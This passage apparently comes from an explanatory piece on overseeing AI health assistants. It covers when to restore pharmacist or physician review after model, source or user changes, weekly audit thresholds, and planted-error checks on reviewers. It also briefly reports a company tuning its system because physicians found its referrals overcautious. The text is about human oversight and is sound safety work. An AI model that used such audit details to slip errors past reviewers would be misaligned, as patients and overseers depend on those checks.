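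A new version of the model is the clearest reason to restore review, since the earlier results came from a different system. The same applies to new instructions, a new search method or a new referral threshold. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians found many of its referrals overcautious. The 91% agreement rate wouldn't cover those extra approvals, so physicians should review them before release even if the rest of the pilot has moved to a later phase. Doctronic also hopes to add drugs to its list, and each new class would need its own phase one.

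In the example service, reviewing every answer from a new model would take at least ten pharmacists. With two, the company could keep most users on the old model and send the new one 75 questions a day. A pharmacist would check all 75 answers in the time she normally spends on audits. After two weeks, she would have checked 1,050 answers, enough to measure an error rate of 5% to within 1.3 percentage points.

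New sources can cause errors even if the model stays the same. When the service adds a collection or replaces a leaflet, it should rerun its planted-error tests on the affected medicines and have a pharmacist review those answers until the results are back to normal. A change in users is harder to notice because nobody at the company decides it. If a clinic for pregnant women starts recommending the assistant, questions about pregnancy could rise from 2% to 10% of the total, and earlier audits would have included few of them. The service should track the mix of subjects, ages and medicines as well as the error rate.

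A service can use audit counts to decide when to restore review. If auditors check 100 unflagged answers a day and 2.3% are wrong, they should expect to find about 16 errors a week. Suppose the service restores review whenever they confirm 25 or more in a week. If the error rate stays the same, this will happen by chance about one week in 40. If the error rate doubles, it will happen in about nine weeks out of ten. A single serious error should prompt an immediate investigation, whatever the weekly count.

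If pharmacists start approving nearly everything, the service can plant errors in the drafts to find out whether the pharmacists have stopped reading closely or the drafts have improved. A pharmacist who normally catches 85% of errors has about a 1% chance of catching five or fewer out of ten. If she catches that few, the service should shorten her queue and have a second pharmacist recheck her recent approvals, starting with the most dangerous medicines.
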